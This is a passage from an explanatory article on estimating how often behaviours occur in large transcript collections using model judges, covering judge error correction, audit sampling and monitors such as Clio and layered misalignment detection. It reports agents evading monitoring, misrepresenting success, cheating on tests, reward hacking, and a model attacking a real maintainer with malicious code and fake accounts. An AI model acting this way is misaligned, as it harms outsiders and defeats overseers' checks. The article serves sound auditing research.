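| Recursive language model (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 131,000 | 44.0 | 56.0 |
| Volt (Ehrlich and Blackman) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8,000 to 1 million | 45.6 | 74.8 |
| Recursive language model (Cao and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 536,000 on average | 59.2 | 64.4 |
| Codex (Cao and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 536,000 on average | 59.2 | 71.8 |
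| *Recursive Agent Harnesses* | GPT-5 | 629,000 on average | 59.2 | 81.4 |

The baseline in the last row comes from Cao and colleagues, and the improvement over Codex is attributed to the system because the model is the same. The average lengths differ, so the two studies may not have used exactly the same questions, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 10 points.

Even with the work divided, GPT-5's score in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* fell from 92.3 at 64,000 tokens to 66.7 at 4 million, with about 15 questions at each length. Part of the drop comes from OOLONG's scoring, which is harsher on large counts. The paper also attributes the drop to cases where the main agent answered without handing out the texts, but it reports elsewhere that the agent wrote a script to hand them out every time.

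Dividing the input can help even with the game transcripts, whose parts depend on one another. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* reports that, at about 175,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B scored 20.7 when reading the input directly and 33.3 as a recursive language model. Training on synthetic tasks that called for similar ways of dividing the work raised the recursive score to 49.5. The weaker Qwen3-30B scored slightly lower as a recursive language model (15.1) than when reading directly (18.7).

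In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to delegate pieces of the game transcripts and another to work alone. The delegating agent scored 32.0 and the lone agent 20.3. The lone agent was 14 times as fast because it had learned to rely on keyword rules. In nearly all of its successful runs, the delegating agent split the transcript without dividing the pieces further.

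### Why search is a poor basis for counting

A system can do worse by searching a collection than by reading all of it. Bertsch and colleagues let GPT-5 search the lines of the game transcripts by keyword and run code, in up to five steps. Its score fell by 16.2 points with one transcript (from 58.7 to 42.6) and by 17.7 points with two.

Cao and colleagues found the same on OOLONG's short texts. GPT-5 scored 59.2 with the full text, 45.5 with the ten most relevant 300-word passages, and 31.4 when it ran its own searches.

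Search works well when a few passages contain the answer, but counting requires finding every relevant text. A search for "error" in the customer-service transcripts would find the conversations that use the word but miss a customer who wrote "that's not what I paid last month". The results wouldn't show how many such conversations the search had missed. They also wouldn't show how common errors are, because they leave out most of the transcripts without errors.

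### How labelling errors distort a count

A judge sometimes labels a text wrongly, especially when the attribute is less clear-cut than those in OOLONG. Let p be the true prevalence of an attribute. The judge's true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of texts with the attribute that it flags. Its false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of texts without the attribute that it flags by mistake. Correct flags then make up p × TPR of the collection and false ones make up (1 − p) × FPR, so

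observed share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose that 1 percent of transcripts contain a threat, and that the judge has a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 5 percent. Then

observed share = 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.9% + 4.95% = 5.85%

In 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain a threat, the judge would flag 585, almost six times the true number. Only 90 of the flagged transcripts, about 15 percent, would contain a threat, and the judge would miss the other 10 that do.

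The same judge does much better on common attributes:

| True prevalence | Observed share | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 5.85% | 15% |
| 8% | 11.8% | 61% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |

This judge overstates any prevalence below one third and understates any above it. If 1 percent of the transcripts contain threats, its labels would agree with correct human labels on 95 percent of the transcripts, near the top of the range that Bertsch and colleagues reported. A judge that never flagged anything would agree on 99 percent. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of quality for rare attributes, and an analyst should report the TPR and FPR separately.

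If the analyst knows both rates, solving the equation for p removes the error:

p = (observed share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 1%

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. It works because each 1-point rise in the true prevalence raises the observed share by the same amount, TPR − FPR, which is 0.85 points here. In the composition test, the counts would lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.85, without the jumps between verdicts seen in the film summaries.

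The correction assumes that the human labels are right, that the judge flags texts with the attribute more often than texts without it, and that its error rates are the same in the whole collection as in the checked sample. When the TPR and FPR are close, the formula divides by a number near zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable.

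The analyst must also estimate both rates, usually from a small sample. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it recognized 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labeled 3 of the other 94 as similar. The FPR of 3.2 percent is therefore based on three mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 9 percent. The study properly accounts for this uncertainty by recalculating each result 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates, and reporting the range.

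For rare attributes, that range can be too wide to be useful. Suppose people check 400 transcripts without threats and find that the judge wrongly flagged 20. The FPR is then probably between 3.1 and 7.6 percent, and the corrected prevalence of threats could be from zero to 3.2 percent. To reduce the standard error of the corrected prevalence to 0.2 percentage points, people would have to label about 16,000 transcripts without threats by hand. Without the judge, they could reach the same precision by labelling about 2,500 transcripts chosen at random.

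When an attribute is rare enough, even an excellent judge's flags are often wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that at a prevalence of 0.1 percent, an FPR of just 0.1 percent makes about half of the flags false. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for pregnancies in police reports of car crashes, avoids this problem by applying the correction only to reports that an earlier stage had selected. About 78 percent of those were true cases, so small errors in the FPR mattered much less.

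For rare attributes, it is simpler to have people read every flagged text. In the example, they would read 585 transcripts and confirm 90 threats. Dividing by the TPR gives 90/0.9 = 100 threats in 10,000 transcripts, or 1 percent. The FPR no longer matters because the readers remove the false positives, but the estimate still depends on the TPR, which is hard to measure. Only about one in 940 of the unflagged transcripts contains a threat, so checking a few hundred of them would usually turn up none, whether the judge misses 10 percent of threats or 30 percent.

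A low TPR can hide a serious problem. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) caught about a fifth of the kinds of defects in an AI agent's conversations, and it flagged nothing in one set of conversations. The formula can't correct a count of zero. But if a judge with a TPR of 20 percent flagged 10 percent of conversations and made no false flags, the formula would put the true prevalence at 50 percent.

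The judge's error rates can also change when the texts change. Suppose the company updates its assistant, and its more informal style raises the judge's FPR from 5 to 6 percent. Threats still appear in 1 percent of transcripts, but the observed share rises to 6.84 percent, and the correction with the old FPR gives 2.2 percent. The company would think threats had doubled when only the judge's error rate had changed. To avoid this, it needs fresh human labels after each update.

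## What this means for audits that rely on models reading transcripts

Developers and government testers run AI systems through thousands of tests and then need to find out what the systems did. After an incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Those transcripts held almost four million messages. At ten seconds per message, one person would need more than five years of full-time work to read them.

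In these audits, a model does most of the reading, usually by label-and-count, in which it labels each transcript and the labels are counted. The people running the audit choose the transcripts and write a question, such as "Did the agent do anything outside its instructions?" The model usually explains its answer for each transcript and cites the relevant messages, which helps people check it. The audit can still mislead if the model reads the wrong transcripts or misunderstands the task, or if readers treat a few confirmed cases as a measure of how often the behavior occurs.

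### Finding a behavior and measuring its rate

An auditor can show that a behavior exists with one confirmed case, however it was found. Estimating how often the behavior occurs also requires knowing how many runs there were, how the transcripts were chosen, and how often the judge is wrong.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. It proves that such incidents happen, but it can't show how often, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. Of the 44 cases, 25 (57 percent) involve both exceeding the task and deception. The share among all incidents could differ, because deceptive incidents may be more likely to get written up or less likely to be discovered.

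*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents evading monitoring and of agents misrepresenting their success, each in around 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions. With that many sessions, the sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points. Errors by the judge could matter much more. A false positive rate of 1 percent would produce about 84 false cases, roughly half of the 172 that make up 2 percent, unless people checked the flags and removed the false ones.

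Docent, a tool that uses a model to help people explore large sets of transcripts, has a good record of finding problems. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes how one group used it on 21,730 agent runs and discovered a bug that leaked test data to one of the agents. Dubois and colleagues note that Docent's developers also found error messages in a safety test called AgentHarm that included a file path containing the word "benchmark", revealing to the model that it was being tested. Anyone can confirm a discovery like this by opening the transcript, even if the tool misses many others. The group with 21,730 runs also concluded that many failed tasks involved an agent not following instructions, but that claim is about frequency, so it depends on how accurately the judge labelled the failures.

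### Which transcripts the model reads

If a behavior occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that a random sample of n transcripts contains no example is

(1 − p)^n

For a behavior in 0.5 percent of runs, a sample of 200 misses it 0.995^200 ≈ 37 percent of the time. An auditor who finds nothing in 200 transcripts can't conclude that the behavior never happens. The usual upper limit is the rate at which finding nothing would have only a 5 percent chance:

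(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.5 percent

If an auditor finds no cases of a behavior in n transcripts, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is roughly 3/n. A developer whose system handles a million tasks a month could therefore find no cases in 200 test runs and still face up to 15,000 a month, even if the tests perfectly resembled real use. An auditor needs 598 transcripts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a behavior that occurs in 0.5 percent of runs.

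These figures assume that the reader catches every case. If a judge has a true positive rate (TPR) below 100 percent, the chance of detecting a case in each transcript falls from p to p × TPR. If the judge catches half of the cases, the chance of finding nothing in the sample of 200 rises from 37 to 61 percent, and the upper limit doubles to 3 percent. By the same reasoning, Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a rate above 5 percent takes about 75 transcripts if people read them and catch 80 percent of cases, or about 120 if a judge reads them and catches half.

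The formula also assumes that the transcripts are independent. Ten runs of each of 20 tasks make 200 transcripts, but if the behavior arises only in certain tasks, the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 200.

Often the sample isn't random. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the company's first scan missed one of its four incidents. The company began with about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and had an agent search them so that it could disclose any incidents quickly. The missed incident was in another set of transcripts that the scan had left out and that also turned out to have internet access, so a better judge would not have caught it. The company noticed that set only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

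The company's later, much larger scan had a filter too, since Claude read only the 1.9 percent of transcripts that showed signs of internet access. That is a sensible way to find more incidents of the same kind, but it provides little evidence about misconduct that leaves no such sign.

Auditors also skew samples on purpose. Mohl and colleagues aimed to have people check 25 transcripts that the judge had flagged and 25 that it hadn't from each benchmark, since a random sample would have contained few true cases. To correct for this, they weighted each checked transcript by the number of transcripts it stood for. Suppose that a judge flags 500 of 10,000 transcripts, and people check 50 of the flagged ones and 50 of the others. They confirm 20 of the flags and find one case that the judge missed. The estimated number of cases is then

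flagged: (20/50) × 500 = 200

not flagged: (1/50) × 9,500 = 190

or 390 in total, which is 3.9 percent. Someone who forgot the weights would report 21 cases in 100 transcripts. Even the correct estimate is fragile, because nearly half of it rests on a single transcript. If the sample had happened to leave that one out, the estimate would have been 2 percent, and the judge would have seemed to catch every case instead of about half.

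Picking extreme cases causes a similar problem for researchers who study the internals of language models. A neuron produces a number, called its activation, for each token. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often collect the passages that activate it most strongly and have a model describe what they have in common. If the 20 strongest passages are all about court rulings, the model will describe them that way, even if the neuron also activates moderately on thousands of passages of other formal writing. The description would be faithful to the 20 passages without representing the neuron's overall activity. It is better, and now common, to include passages from the whole range of activations and test whether the description predicts the neuron's activation on new text.

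### How often judges agree with people

How well a judge reads transcripts depends heavily on what it is looking for. Dubois and colleagues describe a seven-step method that runs from defining the purpose of the analysis to validating the judge and using its results. They illustrate it with a fairly easy case, using Inspect Scout, an open-source program for searching and labelling transcripts.

A model did unexpectedly badly on 40 cybersecurity challenges. The researchers read some of the transcripts and saw that it sometimes declined to continue. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. They then had a model judge read each transcript in full and choose among four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. Early versions of the judge sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading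 the transcript.

On 400 labelled transcripts, the judge reached an F1 score of 0.998 for whether a refusal occurred. (F1 combines the share of true cases that the judge catches with the share of its flags that are right, and 1 is perfect.) It picked the right category 99.0 percent of the time. These scores are high, but the labels came from the researcher, so they mainly show that a model can apply that person's rule. The account names GPT-5 as the judge but gives the score for Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced it. The researchers also widened one definition after seeing the results, and checked the new version against the same labelled set instead of a fresh one.

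Mohl and colleagues set judges a harder task. They looked for four kinds of flaw in the tests that developers use to measure agents' abilities. An agent might have access to the answer, its tools might be broken, the task might be easy to guess, or the required answer format might be unclear. People graded 742 transcripts from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as a flaw. After weighting, the two judges had these true positive rates (TPR) and false positive rates (FPR):

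| Flaw | GPT-5.4: TPR | GPT-5.4: FPR | Claude Sonnet 4.6: TPR | Claude Sonnet 4.6: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| Guessable task | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

Neither judge was better on every flaw. GPT-5.4 caught nearly all the guessable tasks but only a quarter of the unclear formats. Some of these rates are very uncertain. GPT-5.4's true positive rate for broken tools could be anywhere from 42 to 100 percent, because there were few true cases. Its F1 score for that flaw was 0.27, which implies that only about one in six of its flags was right.

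Many false alarms occurred because the judges lacked context. The CORE-Bench benchmark leaves software packages uninstalled because setting them up is part of the task, but the judges reported broken tools. In CVE-Bench, agents are supposed to look for information they shouldn't have, and the judges flagged nearly every transcript for access to the answer. The same judge can therefore have a low false positive rate on one benchmark and a very high one on another, so auditors may learn nothing about the benchmarks by comparing their raw flag rates.

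The judges still found real flaws. In some CORE-Bench tasks, an agent must run a long program and read the labels off the resulting graph. In one transcript, the agent copied the labels from the plotting code without running the program.

The agreement figures may be somewhat too high because the people who graded these transcripts could see the judges' output, which Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding. People can also miss flaws in long, technical transcripts, so some of the judges' apparent false alarms may be correct.

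Giving a judge more material might help, but the evidence is thin. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models check benchmarks for defects, first from the instructions and code alone and then with records of agents' attempts as well. On one benchmark, adding the records raised the number of known defects that Claude Opus 4.6 found from 10 to 11 out of 12. The same auditing process had originally discovered those 12 defects, and results on a second benchmark were mixed.

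### Consistent labels on a very long transcript

A single transcript can now be too long for anyone to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that divides a long run into turns, has models label what the agent was doing in each, and shows the labels on a timeline with links to the source. In the paper's example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent started 79 sub-agents, and together they generated about 13 million tokens.

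Opus 4.7 also served as the judge. It labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels matched for 81.7 percent of them. Pilditch and colleagues stress that this measures consistency, not accuracy. A judge that labelled every output "debugging" would be perfectly consistent. No human labels were available for comparison, and a model may repeat its misunderstandings when it judges its own work.

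The judge had to choose one main label for each of the 580 outputs, so an idea that came up during debugging would count as debugging. Only two outputs were labeled "hypothesising", compared with 56 labeled "reflecting", but the agent may have come up with ideas in more than two. Pilditch and colleagues therefore call a missing label weak evidence that the behavior was absent. An auditor who cares about a rare behavior should ask a separate yes-or-no question about it, so that the judge can report it even when the turn was mainly about something else.

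### When the auditor also creates the test

In some audits, a model produces new transcripts instead of reading existing ones. In Petri, a widely used tool, an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and the computer environment, while the target model responds. A judge then scores the transcript for the behavior of interest.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much the result depends on what the auditor has seen. Some auditors got no extra material. Others got a real codebase to draw on, or transcripts of the target model taking a related benchmark. The table shows the average scores for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. The scale runs from 1 to 10, and each score is based on about 20 audits:

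| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Depending on the auditor and its material, Grok 4.5 looks like a model that almost never cheats or one that does so flagrantly.

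Along with the target's transcripts, the auditors had received the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. Slater and colleagues found that supplying the abstract alone produced most of the increase. The auditors probably learned from it what sort of situation leads a model to cheat, rather than learning the target's particular weaknesses from its transcripts. In a second experiment, which described reward hacking in different terms, the transcripts made no clear difference, while codebases still lowered the scores for three of the four pairs.

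For the other two behaviors, harmful compliance and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), neither kind of material had a consistent effect. But the material could change how models compared with each other. In audits by GPT-5.6 Sol with no extra material, DeepSeek scored much higher than Grok for sycophancy, 5.7 to 3.4. With the codebase, DeepSeek scored lower than Grok, 4.1 to 5.0, though this second gap could be due to chance.

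Three models scored every transcript and agreed only moderately. No people scored any, so it isn't clear how closely the scores match human judgment. Still, a high score from an audit like this is best read as showing that some situation brings out the behavior, but not how often such situations arise.

### From one striking case to a rate

An incident during a hacking exercise led AISI to search its old transcripts. AISI had asked Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

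According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. These actions differed in severity, so a reader who remembers the attack with the fake accounts could easily mistake 21 percent for the rate of similar attacks.

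Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run for AISI, starting just before the model submitted the malicious code. They had the model summarize its work so far, as agents routinely do to free up space in the context window. They then edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue with a simulated internet.

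When asked separately, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, with about four edits, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16 edits, it kept attacking in every replay. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

These are alarming numbers, but they are not rates of attack in ordinary runs. The share of runs that end in an attack is

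(share that reach this point) × (share that continue from it)

and the replays estimate only the second factor. They are most useful for testing explanations. If the model had attacked simply because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real, the edits should have stopped it.

To see whether the behavior was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues used Petri to run eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. In each, a model worked on a hacking challenge with a defined target, after a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what reason it mainly gave when it didn't:

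| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

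This is good evidence that the incident was not a fluke. But the 60 percent rate comes from scenarios modelled on the incident. It would probably be much lower for a random selection of hacking challenges, and lower still for everyday work.

The two zeros also have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it considered an attack wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly couldn't see how to carry one out, so it might attack in an easier scenario. Some models with low rates may also have behaved well because they recognized a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, while Anthropic's newer models raised it far more often. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret because it stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may not have believed anyone could be harmed.

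Published rates of cheating need the same care. UK AISI reports the percentage of cyber test runs in which various models tried to cheat, and every model did so at least some of the time. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported. It warns that its tool may have missed other cases, and it describes its figures as detections, not absolute claims about any model.

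If people confirm every case the judge flags, the published rate is a minimum for the runs examined, unless the reviewers make mistakes. Comparing models also requires the judge to catch the same share of each model's cheating. Suppose two models both cheat in 4 percent of runs, and the judge catches 80 percent of the first model's blatant cheating but 40 percent of the second model's subtler cheating. The published rates would be 3.2 and 1.6 percent, and the second model would appear to cheat half as often.

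Such differences are plausible because models vary in how they justify their actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and did so more than any other model they compared. They also note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's own monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. To compare models fairly, auditors therefore need people to read some unflagged transcripts from each model and check the agent's actions against the task's actual rules instead of relying on the agent's account.

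## What this means for monitoring AI systems in use

An audit covers a fixed set of transcripts, but once a system has users, new transcripts arrive every day. The developer wants to know what people do with the system and whether anything has gone badly wrong, but privacy rules keep most employees from reading the conversations. Anthropic has published an unusually full account of its monitoring tool, Clio (now called Anthropic Insights).

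### How Clio describes a million conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with five main steps:

1. **Describe each conversation.** A small model reads one conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences and without names.
2. **Group similar descriptions.** Software converts each description into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm called k-means puts descriptions with similar numbers together. A large run can produce thousands of groups.
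3. **Name the groups.** A larger model reads 50 random descriptions from the group and 50 from just outside it. It then writes a short summary and a name that set the group apart from its neighbors.
4. **Arrange the groups in a hierarchy.** The model proposes broader categories and assigns each group to one. Code shuffles the list of categories for each assignment, so that a category doesn't benefit from its place in the list.
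5. **Remove private information.** Code drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any group whose summary could identify someone.

This is a form of label-and-count in which the categories come from the texts instead of the analyst. Tamkin and colleagues report that web and mobile app development made up over 10 percent of a million conversations, a figure that comes from code counting the conversations in each group rather than from a model's impression. They estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

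The count still depends on how the analyst draws the sample. For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations directly. For others, they sampled Claude's replies and kept the conversations those came from, which gives long conversations a better chance of inclusion. Suppose that 10 percent of conversations are about coding, and that these contain three times as many replies as the rest. In a small sample of replies, the share about coding would be

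(10 × 3) / (10 × 3 + 90 × 1) = 25 percent

### What the accuracy figures cover

To test Clio's whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, starting from 20 broad categories such as "financial planning and investment". Clio put 94 percent of them in the right category, compared with the 5 percent expected from guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can recover the proportions of common topics.

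However, Clio was given the 20 correct categories. It formed small groups by itself and then sorted them into that list. When it had to invent the categories too, it put a significant share of the conversations about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", where few readers would expect to find them.

Real conversations are also messier than the invented ones, each of which Claude wrote to fit a narrow topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10 percent of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics, but Clio assigns each conversation to only one group.

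As with a judge's labels, high overall accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy in rare categories. If Clio misfiled 6 percent of a million conversations, and 1 percent of those went into a category of 1,000 conversations, that category would gain 600 misfiled ones. Clio's accuracy was 84 percent on a second invented set, about harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to engage with such material and partly to overlapping categories.

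People also checked Clio's separate steps on real data. They compared 200 conversations with Clio's descriptions and judged 93 percent of the descriptions accurate for randomly chosen conversations and 98 percent for conversations that safety software had flagged. The main fault was that descriptions of long conversations left out some of the user's requests, typically the less harmful ones. This is direct evidence that harmful content gets extra weight in real use, but it comes from only about nine inaccurate descriptions. In a check of 5,904 group assignments, about 3 percent of the conversations in each group didn't clearly belong.

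*CALLIOPE* (2026), which presents a newer system for the same purpose, uses a model to check the groups. In one test, the model gets several descriptions, all but one from the same group, and picks the one that doesn't belong. In another, it matches descriptions to the right group. These tests can show that the groups are distinct, but a misleading name could still pass. If a group of ordinary legal questions were named "dangerous legal advice", the model would still match descriptions to it correctly as long as no other group was about law.

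### Names that sound worse than their groups

Anthropic warned three outside research teams about this problem when it let them study Claude's use in 2026. According to Anthropic, ordinary legal guidance may end up in a group called "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without hedging may count as "overconfidence". One cause is the prompt for naming groups, which slightly favors names that clearly describe harm. Another is Claude's tendency to point out even minor problems. The names therefore tend to reflect the most concerning conversations in a group.

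A correct count can therefore still mislead. If 3 percent of conversations fall into "uncredentialed legal advice", a reader may think that Claude gave improper advice in all of them, even though most users only wanted a lease explained.

The question asked about each conversation can have the same effect. If the question is what Claude did wrong, every conversation will be labeled with a fault, so Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic dropped one question from the University of Oxford's results because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups.

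Such mistakes are hard to catch. The outside researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read. Anthropic reports that some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, which nobody could read to check.

The published accuracy figures don't help with these questions because they cover only the topics of conversations, not judgments about Claude's behavior or users' feelings. METR, one of the three groups, separately tested the judgment it relied on, which was Claude's estimate of how long coding tasks would have taken without AI. It compared such estimates with known times from an earlier study and found that the two correlated, though this doesn't rule out estimates that are consistently too high.

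Clio will also group the same conversations differently each time it runs, so a topic can seem to shrink because Clio split it in two. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence by sorting conversations into fixed categories, and using the open-ended groups only to learn what each category contains.

### How a minimum group size hides rare events

Clio drops small groups because a description of a few people's conversations could reveal who they are. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of Clio's privacy protections, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. In a sample of 250,000, that minimum would hide any group making up less than 0.02 percent of the conversations. A behavior could then occur almost 2,000 times a month on a service with 10 million monthly conversations and never appear in the results.

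The minimum applies regardless of severity, so a group of 49 threats would be dropped while a group of 50 requests for birthday poems would be kept. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially to protect privacy, which will hide more groups. It also merges some groups that are too small, so a rare activity may appear under a name that covers several different activities.

Removing the minimum would not be enough to reveal the one threat among the customer-service transcripts. K-means assigns every conversation to a group, and this one would probably join others about closing an account. If that group had 1,000 members, the threat would have a 5 percent chance of being among the 50 descriptions that the naming model reads. Even then, the model's instructions are to choose a name that reflects most of them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single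 case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behavior is absent.

Anthropic's safety staff do run Clio without the minimum, under strict access controls. Grouping helps them find harm that is visible only across many conversations. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the large group led the staff to a coordinated network, which they removed.

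### Summaries of summaries

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic monitors a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Telling the two apart may require looking at many requests together.

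A model first condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and reports on what the user is doing and what harm it might cause. The report cites representative interactions for people to check. The models also look for harms that aren't on their list. For example, they flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though the instructions hadn't specifically covered such attempts.

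People judged 96 percent of the first-stage summaries accurate enough for deciding whether an interaction was harmful, and 98 percent complete enough. The second stage is a one-pass summary of those summaries, and Sumers and colleagues say its quality is harder to measure. When a report suggested a violation, reviewers read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This is sensible because reviewers can use the cited interactions to check whether the worst behavior is real and the random ones to check whether it is typical. Sumers and colleagues call the reports highly reliable but give no figure. The procedure also couldn't identify harmful users whose reports looked innocent.

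Reports of this kind are a poor source of rates. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that percentages rarely survive more than a few retellings, so calculating rates with code from labels on individual interactions is safer.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring AI agents that work inside the company. Probes examine a model's internal activity, a second model reviews what the agent did, and further layers investigate. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents to measure what share of known cases it catches, though new incidents may not resemble old ones. It also audits current traffic, which can reveal cases the system missed, but if serious cases are rare, a small audit will usually find none. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that it could not yet confidently measure how much its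 monitoring missed in open-ended real traffic.

Adding layers can also increase the number of missed cases. If each layer receives only what the previous one passed on, three layers that each pass on 90 percent of true cases will together catch about 73 percent (0.9³).

### Alarms and rates

Typical and worrying behavior need different summaries, so a monitor needs two outputs. One is an alarm, which should cover every conversation, flag too much rather than too little, and send serious cases to a person. The other is an estimate of how often each behavior occurs, which should come from a random sample and use the same question and the same judge each time.

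Random samples and alarms can't replace each other. A random sample makes a bad alarm because it can easily miss rare misconduct. The number of alarms is a bad measure of how often misconduct occurs, since it also depends on how much the judge catches. If serious misconduct occurs in 20 conversations a month, and an improved judge catches 16 of them instead of 8, the alarms will double even though the misconduct hasn't changed.

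In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Like METR's catalogue of incidents, these reports show what can happen but not how often.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), by contrast, gives rates from a sample of 250,000 conversations over one week. About 0.51 percent of American conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for, and 0.002 percent broke the company's election rules. If all 250,000 conversations were American, the first figure represents about 1,275 conversations, with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points, and the last represents five. The true rate of violations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0006 to 0.005 percent, and a judge that wrongly flagged one conversation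 in 50,000 would report five violations even if there were none.

The two outputs can also improve each other. Tamkin and colleagues grouped the conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged and looked for groups that a model rated as harmless. They found many false alarms about résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A person reading one alarm at a time might have taken these for isolated mistakes.

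### When the measurement changes

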